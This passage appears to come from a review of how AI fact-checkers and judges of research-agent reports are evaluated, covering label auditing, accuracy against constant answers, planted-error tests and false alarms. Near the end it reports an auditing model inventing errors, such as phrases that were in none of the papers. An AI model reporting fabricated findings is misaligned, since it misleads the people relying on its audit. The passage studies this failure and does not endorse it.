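The FDA adds that even a coin flip in place of the third test would improve the apparent agreement. The same is true of the older test sets. Settling the 29 disagreements on SciFact by coin flip would have raised DeepFact-Eval's accuracy from 84.6% to about 92%, and doing the same on Factcheck-Bench would have raised it from 82% to 91%. The published estimates of 94.7% and 93.0% are only two or three points higher. The researchers gave reasons for their decisions when they re-examined the disagreements, but the size of the increase is not evidence of the agent's quality. As in Wang and colleagues' re-annotation, mistakes among the unexamined agreements would also lower the estimates. If 5% of the 159 SciFact labels that the agent matched were wrong, the 94.7% estimate would fall to about 90%.

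The rise in the specialists' accuracy from 60.8% to 90.9% doesn't have this problem, because Huang and colleagues fixed the correct labels of the known-answer claims in advance and no challenge could alter them. Bad audits sometimes made the specialists' labels worse. So the study gives good evidence that audits help people catch planted errors, and much weaker evidence about how accurate the agents are.

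The order in which agents take part also affects their scores. When a label changes, the challenger gains a point, and any other agent that had agreed with the old label loses one. DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three rounds, while most of the evaluators that Huang and colleagues later compared with it never had a chance to challenge a label. Huang and colleagues skipped further audits because none of those evaluators beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims. But a less accurate evaluator can be right about some labels that DeepFact-Eval got wrong.

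### How far the safeguards go

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions could gradually fit the labels to the agents' style of reasoning or habits of searching. If every agent relied on snippets, for instance, they might all accept the false claim about the Tarn 12's battery, and an auditor who saw only their evidence would have little reason to object. The plan for maintaining DeepFact-Bench includes several precautions:

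- Maintainers keep testing the labels against hidden known-answer claims and start an audit only when a new agent does better on them than the current labels do.
- Experts repeat the audit once revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels.
- Each version comes with a record of its changes, and every published score must name the version used.

The known-answer claims are the best of these, because their labels don't depend on any agent. But only 23 of them are supported, so they would be slow to reveal that an agent had started rejecting too many true claims. The specialists' final accuracy of 90.9% means they made 13 mistakes. If all 13 were on planted errors, the specialists still caught 89% of those, but if all 13 were on supported claims, they wrongly rejected more than half of the 23. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases, and an agent that rejects too many true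 claims could even look like an improvement. A more even mix of supported claims and planted errors, or separate accuracy figures for each, would largely fix this.

The 5% rule should come into force quickly, given that the specialists changed their label on a quarter of the known-answer claims in the first audit. But if the experts then review only the labels that agents have changed, the errors that everyone shares will survive. About a month after the audits, Huang and colleagues had the specialists relabel ordinary claims, including ones that had caused no dispute, and 92.7% of the new labels matched the old. However, the same people did the relabelling with the agents' verdicts and arguments in front of them, so the figure measures their consistency rather than their accuracy.

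Recording versions makes scores comparable, but it doesn't remove bias already in the labels. The FDA's remedy is to also re-check some of the cases on which the two sides agree. For a test set of research claims, a specialist who hasn't seen any agent's verdict could check a random sample of undisputed claims. The sample would have to be fairly large to give a precise estimate, and the specialist would need far more time per claim than in the first round of this study, when specialists working alone missed many errors.

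## Tests on claims with expert labels

After three rounds of audits, the labels in DeepFact-Bench were about 91% accurate on the hidden test claims. They aren't perfect, but they make it possible to compare evaluators on the same research claims. Huang and colleagues ran seven systems on the 621 test claims, which come from 15 reports in five fields. They merged the labels "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported".

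Four of the systems (SAFE, FIRE, Factcheck-GPT and VeriScore) judge small facts from search snippets. The team also turned two general research agents into fact-checkers. One is SmolAgents, which had taken part in the first audit, and the other is GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that plans queries, retrieves passages and writes up what it finds. The seventh system is the team's own DeepFact-Eval, which asks detailed questions about whole documents. All seven ran on GPT-4.1, and the team also tried DeepFact-Eval with other models.

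| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| GPT-Researcher, larger search budget | 68.3% | 66.1% | 99.2% | $0.28 |
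| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 58.0% | 86.7% | $0.62 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, five claims together | 77.9% | 78.5% | 88.2% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | Not reported |

Precision is the share of an evaluator's "supported" verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of supported claims that the evaluator judged to be supported.

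### What a constant answer would score

An accuracy of 58.5% is no better than a program would get by answering "supported" for every claim. Of the 621 claims in the test set, 120 have planted errors, and 27.0% of the other 501, or about 135, are unsupported. That leaves about 366 supported claims, which is 59% of the total.

All four snippet checkers scored below the constant answer, although FIRE came within half a point of it. GPT-Researcher beat it by ten points and DeepFact-Eval by about 24. The constant answer would be useless in practice because it never finds an error, and accuracy alone can hide that kind of failure in an evaluator.

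### Two ways of being wrong

A more informative measure is what share of the unsupported claims each system catches and what share of the supported ones it wrongly flags. Huang and colleagues don't report these rates, but we can estimate them from the precision and recall if 60% of the claims are supported.

Take DeepFact-Eval and 100 claims, 60 of them supported. With a recall of 88.2%, it passes about 53 of the 60 and wrongly flags 7, or 12%. With a precision of 85.7%, those 53 make up 85.7% of everything it passes, so it passes about 62 claims in total, and about 9 of them are unsupported. It therefore misses 9 of the 40 unsupported claims (22%) and catches 78%. The same calculation gives these estimates for the other systems:

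| System | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 78% | 63% |
| SAFE | 81% | 59% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 63% | 49% |
| FIRE | 61% | 42% |
| GPT-Researcher | 26% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims together | 59% | 11% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 78% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 81% | 8% |

The snippet checkers reject too many good claims. The evidence for a research claim is rarely in a single snippet, and these checkers tend to return "unsupported" when the search finds no match. SAFE catches as many bad claims as the best version of DeepFact-Eval, but it also flags more than half of the good ones.

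This is partly because the test counts a whole sentence as unsupported if one fact in it fails, so a checker can be reasonably good at judging individual facts and still do badly. If each sentence has four facts and errors are independent, a checker that passes 80% of true facts will pass only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of fully supported sentences, which is almost exactly SAFE's recall. The test also puts SAFE at a slight disadvantage by counting a sentence as an error if SAFE considers all of its facts irrelevant.

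GPT-Researcher has the opposite problem. It passes almost every supported claim, but also about three quarters of the unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues say this is because it accepts "fuzzy topical support", meaning that it treats pages on the right subject as evidence even if they don't establish the claim. For example, it would accept an article about fast-charging buses as evidence for the claim about the Tarn 12's battery.

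Giving GPT-Researcher a larger search budget didn't fix this. Its cost per claim rose by over 50%, it passed slightly more claims of both kinds, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points. This makes sense if the fault is in how it reads evidence, because a longer search produces more pages on the same subject.

Huang and colleagues describe the lenient profile as typical of general research agents, but their figures for SmolAgents are inconsistent. If its precision and recall referred to supported claims, as the paper says, its accuracy would be about 54%, not the reported 68.8%. The figures are consistent if precision and recall refer to unsupported claims. In that case, SmolAgents was strict, catching 87% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flagging about 42% of the supported ones, and the only evidence for the lenient profile comes from GPT-Researcher.

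### How solid is DeepFact-Eval's lead?

When the team repeatedly resampled the 15 reports, DeepFact-Eval beat GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 23.3) and SmolAgents by 15.0 points (9.5 to 20.5). These intervals account for the small number of reports but not for bias in the labels, which DeepFact-Eval had helped to revise. The GPT-5 version was the last to challenge the labels, so its 87.2% is probably the most inflated figure in the table.

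This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-Researcher would need about 89 more correct verdicts to close it, and none of the other systems beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims.

The procedure also seems to matter more than the model. DeepFact-Eval scored 81.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model. Even with Qwen3-32B, it scored higher than any of the other six systems did with GPT-4.1.

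### What a flag is worth

Someone who uses an evaluator sees a list of flagged claims and wants to know how many of the flags are right. This depends on both the evaluator and how common unsupported claims are in the report.

Suppose DeepFact-Eval catches 78% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 12% of supported ones, and it checks two reports with 100 claims each.

| | 27 unsupported claims | 10 unsupported claims |
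|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 21 | 8 |
| Supported claims flagged | 9 | 11 |
| Share of flags that are right | 71% | 42% |
| Unsupported claims missed | 6 | 2 |

The evaluator is equally good in both columns, but most of its flags in the better report are false alarms, because there are many more supported claims to flag by mistake. The claims it passes are also more reliable in the better report, where about 3% are unsupported, compared with about 8% in the other.

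These figures are calculated from published averages, and nobody has measured them on real reports. The planted errors may distort them, since they make up 120 of the 255 unsupported claims. An edited figure may be easy to catch because the original is still on the web, while a research agent's own mistake may have no such clear counterpart. In the extreme case, if DeepFact-Eval caught all 120 planted errors, it would have caught only about 79 of the 135 natural ones (59%), and the share of correct flags would fall to 64% in the first report and 35% in the second. If planted errors are harder to catch than natural ones, the true figures are better than those in the table.

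The team favoured doubtful claims, so the 27% is also not the error rate of a typical report. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) provide another estimate in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, though for chatbot answers rather than research reports. They collected answers from eleven language models to questions based on misleading Japanese social media posts, and had three professional annotators label each of the 1,913 claims in the answers. Of the claims that could be evaluated, the evidence supported 53% and refuted 14%, and the annotators couldn't settle the other 32%. The annotators could use only evidence from a list of approved Japanese websites, which probably accounts for some of the undecided claims.

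The share of bad claims in these answers is therefore 14% if only refuted claims count as bad, or 47% if undecided claims count too, as they do in DeepFact-Bench's two-label scores. If DeepFact-Eval caught refuted and undecided claims equally often, about 85% of the claims it flagged in such a set would lack support, but only about a quarter of the flagged claims would be false.

Niwa and colleagues also gave six language models evidence and had them judge the claims. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, so an overall average mostly reflects accuracy on the easier, supplementary claims. Huang and colleagues rated claims by importance when choosing them but don't report accuracy at each level of importance.

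### What checking a report costs

DeepFact-Eval costs an estimated $1.16 per claim, or about $64 for a report with 55 claims, at OpenAI's token prices from December 2025. Nearly nine tenths of this pays for text that the model reads, so most of the cost comes from reading whole documents.

Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost to $0.21 per claim, or about $12 per report. Accuracy drops from 83.4% to 76.3%, so the report would have about 13 wrong verdicts instead of 9. Almost all of the additional errors are on unsupported claims, although Huang and colleagues call the loss minor. The grouped version wrongly flags about as many supported claims as the full version, but the share of unsupported claims it misses rises from about 22% to 41%. If 15 of the 55 claims were unsupported, the full version would miss about three and the grouped version about six. The full version costs $52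 more per report and would catch roughly three more errors, at about $18 each. That may be worth paying if the report informs a medical or legal decision, but not if nobody will rely on it.

Both versions cost less than human annotators. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for labels from three annotators. At that rate, 55 claims would cost over $400. The specialists who labelled DeepFact-Bench earned about $30 an hour and spent up to 25 minutes on each claim in the first round, so that round cost up to about $12.50 per claim.

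Grouping claims might not have to reduce accuracy. *EAVer*, an evaluator by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), groups claims about the same person or event and searches only if the model is unsure about at least one of them. It then keeps a short note of the evidence for the rest of the group, which avoids repeated searches. In a test of older checkers that treat each claim separately, between 24% and 67% of the links they retrieved for one answer were repeats. EAVer averaged about three searches per answer, while the older systems averaged between 16 and 107, and it had a better overall score than any of them on both of the team's test sets. Unlike DeepFact-Eval, it uses a model specially trained to work this way. The answers it checked were general ones, so it is not yet known whether the method works for technical reports.

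### The same checkers on other claims

The same paper also gives evidence that a checker's error profile can vary between benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues tested three snippet checkers, SAFE, FIRE and VeriScore, on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labelled claims from long chatbot answers. The benchmark's 380 answers come from several older collections, including biographies and general questions, according to *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). All three checkers were too lenient on these claims. SAFE passed 66% of the unsupported claims, VeriScore 50% and FIRE 48%. On DeepFact-Bench, SAFE passed only about 19% of the unsupported claims.

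The unit of measurement could explain much of the difference. FaStFact-Bench scores small facts individually. If a checker passes 66% of false facts and 80% of true ones, it will pass all the facts in a sentence with one false fact and three true ones only 34% of the time (0.66 × 0.8³). The same verdicts can therefore look lenient when scored by fact but strict when scored by sentence. The subject matter probably contributes too, since a search about a well-known person returns plenty of text that resembles the claim, while a search about a specialised finding may return nothing close.

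These figures are somewhat uncertain because Zheng and colleagues scored only claims that were worded closely enough to one in the answer key, and FIRE's often weren't. Still, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42% of the unsupported claims without searching, fewer than any of the three checkers did. For general knowledge, a strong model's memory can be more useful than a few search snippets.

### Claims from scientific databases

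A newer test avoids the problem of agents revising their own answer key. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* by Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) uses 718 one-sentence claims from five databases that specialists maintain, covering molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. For example, a claim that a particular object is a planet orbiting a particular star is labeled "support" if the database lists the planet as confirmed, and "refute" if astronomers first published it as a planet and later rejected it. In three of the five sets, the team removed claims that a language model could answer from memory. Evaluators could also answer "uncertain", which counts as a miss.

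All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and searched scientific papers instead of the open web. FIRE agreed with the labels on about 55% of the claims, in an average weighted by set size. Since 56% of the labels are "support", FIRE again did no better than answering "support" every time. PaperQA2, an agent that searches for papers and ranks summaries of their evidence, reached about 66%. The general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex each reached 68%. The team's own system, ProClaim, scored highest at 73% but led on only two of the five sets.

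The nuclear physics claims show how badly a failed search can mislead. Of the 85 claims, which concern excited states of atomic nuclei, 77 are true. FIRE answered "uncertain" on about 10 and got about 68 wrong. Only eight claims are labeled "refute", so FIRE must have rejected at least 60 true ones. Claude Code answered "uncertain" on 65% of the claims. It scored only 22%, but an evaluator that reports it found too little is much more useful to a reader than one that calls established results false.

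Ai and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simpler experiment on 406 of the biology claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the labels on 52.2% of the claims when given five abstracts from a search, and on 60.3% when given one abstract that an expert had picked. In both cases it returned "refute" too often, because it treated a lack of support as evidence against the claim.

The team also found that extracted facts helped the model more than full texts did. On a sample of 200 claims, they gave it the same retrieved papers in different forms. It agreed with the labels on 65% of claims when it saw the abstracts, 70% with full texts where these were available, and 77% with a list of relevant facts extracted from the papers, each marked as supporting, opposing or neutral. The model may overlook details in a long text, which could also explain why DeepFact-Eval's follow-up questions help.

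### Judging the output of research agents

The claims in these databases are short and tidy, unlike the output of a research agent. AJ-Bench (Shi et al., April 2026) is closer to real use. Its search part has 61 tasks, with answers from the research products of Google, xAI and Perplexity. One task is to find three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States in 2024, with sources. The judge decides whether each item in the answer meets the requirements. People wrote the criteria and labelled the answers for 52 of the tasks, known as deep search. Six language models voted on the labels for the other nine, so the results on those tasks are weaker evidence.

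Shi and colleagues compared the same models with and without tools for opening web pages. The results below are for the 52 deep search tasks.

| Judge | Correct items rejected | Incorrect items accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without tools | 49% | 21% | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools | 17% | 36% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5-mini without tools | 38% | 39% | 68.4 |
| GPT-5-mini with tools | 28% | 37% | 75.7 |

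The F1 scores depend heavily on the mix of correct and incorrect items, although they suggest a clear improvement. The published rates imply that about 66% of the items are correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have an F1 of about 80. GPT-5-mini scores below that even with tools, and DeepSeek scores barely above it. Several stronger models scored only about 81 without tools.

The results look better when measured by accuracy. By the same calculation, tools raised DeepSeek's accuracy from about 60% to 76% and GPT-5-mini's from about 62% to 69%, compared with 66% for a judge that accepts everything. Access to evidence did help, but once DeepSeek could open pages, it accepted many more incorrect items as well as rejecting far fewer correct ones. For a judge meant to find errors, this is partly a step backwards, and neither the F1 score nor the accuracy shows it.

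Most of the remaining mistakes happened after the judge had found its evidence. Shi and colleagues analyzed DeepSeek's failures on deep search and found that it had failed to use a tool or chosen the wrong one in about 6% of them. It misread the tool's output in about 40% and drew the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence in about 54%. When DeepSeek reasoned at length before answering, that last share rose to about 68% and its F1 fell to 79.3, but GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 75.7 to 79.2 with more reasoning.

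## Experiments with planted errors

The tests described so far all needed people to decide which claims were true, and those people often made mistakes. A planted-error experiment largely avoids this problem. The experimenter takes a sound report, makes one known change for the worse, and checks whether the evaluator's score falls. For example, if a report says an electric bus has a range of 310 kilometres, the experimenter might change this to 410 and submit both versions. The rest of the text stays the same, so a consistent difference between the two scores must come from the change.

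The experimenter also knows where the error is and can add more errors to see whether the score keeps falling. Huang and colleagues tested their specialists with planted errors based on the mistakes research agents make when they collect, analyse or generalise from sources.

Planted errors vary greatly in size, so a detection rate means little without a description of the errors. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark built from scientific papers, uses changes that invalidate a paper's central claims, while one change described below removes a single letter from a verb.

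### Outdated reports

Ben Avraham and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind to compare DREAM with the two halves of DeepResearch Bench, RACE (which scores quality) and FACT (which checks citations). The largest experiment tested whether outdated reports get lower scores. The team chose 20 questions with fast-changing answers, such as the TikTok deadline and the policies of the current pope, and had an open-source research agent write three reports on each. For one report, the agent could use everything available in December 2025. For the other two, its instructions and search tool limited it to material from before January 2025 or January 2024.

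| Information up to | DREAM, key facts | RACE, comprehensiveness | RACE, insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.35 | 50.02 | 50.54 |
| January 2025 | 44.80 | 50.04 | 48.78 |
| January 2024 | 22.34 | 44.81 | 41.68 |

RACE hardly penalized reports that were almost a year out of date. On comprehensiveness, it scored the January 2025 report above the current one for ten of the 20 questions. One question, about a US government Bitcoin reserve, distorts the average because its score rose from 48.34 to 79.21 with the older report. Without that question, the older reports scored only 1.6 points lower on average. DREAM scored the January 2025 report lower for 18 of the 20 questions, all except those on protein structure prediction and the supply of GLP-1 drugs.

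RACE marked down the two-year-old reports by more than the table suggests, because its ratio formula compresses differences. An insight score of 50.54 means the report's total was about 102% of the yardstick's, and a score of 41.68 means about 71%, so the total fell by roughly 30%. DREAM's score fell by 72% over the same period. DREAM was clearly more sensitive, but comparing their point drops directly exaggerates the difference.

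DREAM's result also follows partly from its design, because its key-fact questions came from research done in December 2025. On the question about the pope, DREAM's score fell from 64 to 0 because the older reports could not include a pope elected in May 2025. A test of whether reports are up to date should produce this drop, so the result confirms that the method works as intended but is not surprising.

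The agent also researched and wrote each report separately, rather than editing the current reports to make the older ones, so two reports on the same question can differ in many ways besides the age of their sources. This makes the score for any single question unreliable, but it doesn't explain why scores fell in 18 of 20 cases. If age made no difference, at least that many scores would fall in about one in 5,000 experiments.

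### Flawed arguments and well-cited falsehoods

For the experiment on reasoning, Ben Avraham and colleagues used ten questions that require several steps of analysis, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. The agent wrote a sound report and a flawed one on each question from the same sources. The flawed reports were just as fluent, but contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and selectively chosen evidence. On average, DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower for the flawed reports, and RACE's about 9%. RACE scored several flawed reports higher than their sound counterparts.

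RACE's score can reasonably fall less, because it also covers qualities such as readability, which the flaws left intact. Because the score is a ratio, it understates the fall. A report that drops from 50 to 45.5 has lost 9% of its score but about 17% of its underlying total. DREAM's grader is also instructed to deduct points from the reasoning score for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and ignored counter-evidence, which closely match the planted flaws. It is harder to justify the cases in which RACE preferred the flawed report.

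The remaining experiment tested whether the graders could detect false claims whose cited pages support them. The team wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a false one on the same topic, and gave every claim a citation to a page that supports it. They made batches of 15 claims, replaced a growing share of the true ones with their false counterparts, and gave each batch to both graders. As the share of false claims rose, DREAM's factuality score fell at nearly the same rate, while FACT's score stayed at about 100%.

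FACT's score could not change, because FACT checks only whether the cited page supports each claim, and each false claim also has a page that supports it. The score is 15/15 whether none, five or all 15 of the claims are false. FACT made no mistakes by its own standard, and a single pair would have been enough to demonstrate this limitation.

The evidence for DREAM is weaker than the near-straight line suggests, because most of the false claims are famous myths. They include a flat Earth, humans living alongside dinosaurs, a staged moon landing, and people using only 10% of their brains. A language model could reject these from memory, and the team didn't test a judge without search on the same claims, so the experiment doesn't show how much searching contributed. A better test would have used obscure errors that a model is unlikely to know from memory, such as a false number of council seats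 in Norvale.

Some pairs are also less clear-cut. One "false" claim is that widespread adoption of electric cars may increase emissions because of battery production, but a careful evaluator might call it undecided because it is hedged. Another pair contrasts the claim that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity with the claim that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume. Both could be true, because the first is a share of transactions and the second is a share of volume. The team also fed the claims directly into the graders, so the experiment didn't test whether DREAM would have selected them from a long report.

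All three samples are small, and the same people designed the tests and DREAM. The direction of the results is still credible, especially for RACE and FACT, whose blind spots follow from how they work. The size of the effects is much less certain. The 40% fall, for example, depends on how many flaws the reports contained and how serious they were, and another team's planted flaws might produce a much smaller fall.

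### REFLECT

In *Time to REFLECT*, Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026) tested judges they hadn't built. Their benchmark, REFLECT, appeared that May and contains 472 pairs, each with a reference text and a damaged version of it. The damage is in a research agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its tool use in 132, and its final report in 200. The reasoning and tool-use pairs come from agents' traces.

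A language model made each change under instructions to keep it small, plausible and confined to one place. In one original trace, the agent found results from one dark-matter experiment and then searched for another. In the damaged version, it searches for the first one again. In one report, "admits" became "admit", and in another, two citation numbers were swapped. In a report about crops, "selenate" became "selenite", which is a different compound. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked that each damaged version contained the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit caused no other serious problem. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86.

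Each of 14 language models scored the two versions separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows the success rates of six of them on whole traces and whole reports.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
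| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The best overall results among the 14 models were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on report quality. No model led in all three areas. GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, did best on reasoning and came within a point of the best result on report quality. With 200 report pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so the order of the leading judges is uncertain. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

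These judges had a fixed context and could not search. The published prompts contain the user's question, the agent's trace or one step of it, and instructions to give scores, but provide no tools. The results therefore don't show how well DeepFact-Eval or another investigating evaluator would detect the same errors. For example, a judge with search could look up which selenium compound the studies used, while these judges had to recall it.

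"Report quality" also covers much more than factual accuracy. Of the 200 report pairs, 29 contain a false or invented statement, 26 a bad citation, and 28 a claim whose evidence was removed. The other 117 involve poor expression, incoherence, missing topics or digressions. The best judge succeeded on 51.8% of the 83 pairs about facts and evidence, so minor language errors alone don't explain the low overall figure.

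### Why a score below 50% can be better than guessing

The 47.5% success rate can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin flip, because the judges scored each version separately and *Time to REFLECT* counts a tie as a failure. Suppose a judge gives both versions the same score in 100 of 200 pairs, scores the original higher in 95, and scores the damaged version higher in five. Its success rate is 47.5%, although it scored the original higher in 95% of the pairs without a tie. A judge with no ties that scored the original higher in 95 pairs and the damaged version higher in 105 would have the same success rate, but it would be no better than a coin flip.

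The published rates don't separate ties from wrong preferences, but ties must be common. Qwen3-32B didn't prefer the original in any of the 140 reasoning pairs, while a judge that scored at random without ties would have preferred the original in about 70. By far the most likely explanation is that Qwen3-32B gave nearly every pair equal scores.

Counting ties as failures is still reasonable for a test of sensitivity, because a tie means that the error had no effect on the score. But the rule makes 50% the wrong benchmark for guessing. A judge whose scores vary from run to run will also sometimes give the original a higher score without having noticed the error. Scoring two identical copies of each report would show how often this happens.

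### Passages, whole texts and several candidates

Judges did much better when they scored only the step or passage that contained the change. The table gives success rates for the four models that REFLECT tested both ways. Each model used a list of scoring criteria.

| Judge | Reasoning, whole trace | Reasoning, one step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
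| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Every judge also improved, by 3 to 34 points, when it gave a single overall score instead. This supports checking reports claim by claim. One wrong word may not change a whole-number score for a long report, but it makes up a much larger part of a paragraph.

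Users would probably see smaller gains, because the experimenters knew which passage to show the judge. Someone checking a new report with 40 passages would have to score all of them, and some sound passages would get low scores too. They also wouldn't have a clean copy to compare with. A judge that always gives the original 3.8 and the damaged version 3.6 would get a perfect result on this benchmark, but a user who saw only the 3.6 would have no reason to suspect an error.

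The list of criteria helped all four judges on reports. For single passages, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 23.2% to 56.9%. Some of this gain may come from fewer ties, since an average of several scores can take more values than one whole number. The effect was mixed on reasoning traces, and Qwen3-32B did worse with the criteria when it judged single steps.

Judges were better at detecting some faults when they read the full report, such as drift from the question and shallow reflection, where an agent summarises its findings without identifying what is missing. In a report on why Ethiopian universities adopt digital technology, one edit introduced drift by turning a sentence about institutional readiness into one about the design of learning software. The new sentence reads well and could be true, but it moves away from the question. An evaluator that only checks individual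 claims would also have trouble detecting drift, because every sentence in a digression can be correct.

In REFLECT, judges also had to pick the original from a group that included four to seven damaged versions. Judges are often used in a similar way, when a system writes several reports and keeps the one with the highest score. Success rates were lower than with pairs, and the drop was largest for traces. Some decline is inevitable, because the original has to beat every alternative instead of just one, and picking at random would succeed only 12.5% to 20% of the time. Still, a success rate measured on pairs overstates how reliably a judge will find the best of several candidates.

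### From planted errors to natural ones

An evaluator that fails a planted-error test has a weakness, provided the error matters. If a report's score stays the same after someone inserts false claims, a high score can't be evidence that the report is accurate. Passing the test is weaker evidence about the evaluator, because it shows only that the evaluator can react to the kinds of errors the experimenters thought of and managed to create.

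The best direct comparison of planted and natural faults comes from a different field. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that judges financial spreadsheets. For each of 109 criteria, they prepared one spreadsheet that met the criterion and one with a planted violation, and ran the judge three times on each. To test it on natural faults, they had experts grade 12 spreadsheets that AI agents had produced for real tasks, and compared the judge's verdicts with the experts'.

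| | Planted violations | Real work by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Violations missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Sound items wrongly flagged | 0.31% | 1.82% |

The judge missed natural faults more than three times as often as planted ones. One likely reason is that the planted violations were unambiguous, while real work contains borderline cases. Expert mistakes may also explain some of the difference, since the correct labels for the real spreadsheets aren't certain. The sample was also small, at twelve spreadsheets, and the criteria concerned things like clear labels and consistent formulas rather than claims about the world. Still, the comparison suggests that results on planted errors can overstate how well an evaluator finds natural ones, even when the criteria are the same.

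Natural errors in research reports may also come from a misleading page that the evaluator finds too, whereas an error planted by editing a sentence usually has no page to support it. The false claims used by Ben Avraham and colleagues are more realistic in this respect because real pages support them, though many are too well known.

A judge's overall success rate also depends on the mix of errors in the benchmark. REFLECT used traces and reports from real research agents to check that its categories of error occur in practice, but it includes similar numbers of most types. It has 30 pairs with poor expression and 29 with false or invented statements, regardless of the ratio in real reports.

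Where people choose to plant errors can also affect the results. For the FIND benchmark, described in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025), financial experts planted a contradiction in each of 500 long documents, most of them financial or economic. The instructions didn't ask the experts to vary the position, so the passages that reveal the contradictions are on average only 30% of the way through the document. GPT-5 found 64% of the contradictions, and the newer GPT-5.5 found 76%. According to *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), by Kensho, the company behind the benchmark, models have more trouble with passages that appear late. Their scores might therefore be lower if the contradictions were spread evenly.

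Planting errors can also be slow. Creating, annotating and reviewing each contradiction in FIND took two hours on average. Letting a language model make the edits is faster, but people still have to check them, as they did for REFLECT.

### False alarms

If a test counts only the planted errors an evaluator finds, an evaluator that flags every sentence gets full marks. REFLECT prevents this by comparing a judge's scores for two versions of a report, so a judge that gives both the same low score only gets a tie. But because success depends only on which version scores higher, the comparison doesn't show how often a judge would reject a sound report.

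A more direct approach is to count every flag that doesn't match a planted error as a false alarm. This assumes that the original text was correct, and it often isn't. When Lovering and colleagues had GPT-5 look for contradictions in 50 unedited research papers, it reported 196. The team judged 136 (69%) to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. Anyone who assumed the papers were correct would have counted all 136 as false alarms. Half of the papers were chosen because their authors had later corrected an inconsistency, so the sample may have had more errors than usual. But a research agent's report is unlikely to have fewer errors than a published paper.

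An evaluator's detection rate doesn't count the errors it invents, so any flags beyond the planted errors need checking too. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro could find typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir" planted in research papers. When the model had to check eight papers at once, it found only four of 144 planted errors. It also reported absurd phrases that appeared in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel". The researchers supplied only links, so the model may not have managed to open the papers.

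An automatic search of the original text for the reported words would have exposed these inventions. Most false alarms are harder to identify, because the flagged sentence exists and the question is whether it is true. In the same study, the model missed all three errors planted in one paper but reported six others, and the researchers couldn't say whether those six were real. Settling such cases requires someone who knows the subject, so measuring false alarms requires much of the expert labelling that planted errors were supposed to avoid.

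## What the evaluators report about deployed research systems

Developers built these evaluators mainly to compare research products. The results go out of date quickly because companies often replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

### Nine systems in 2025

Wang and colleagues ran DeepResearchEval's fact-checking agent on 900 reports, which nine commercial systems wrote for the same 100 tasks. They collected DeepSeek's reports on November 10, 2025, and nearly all the others between August 19 and September 8. The dates they give for Claude fall before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so the table's Claude row may describe an earlier model. The table shows the average number of statements per report under each label, and its last column is calculated from those averages.

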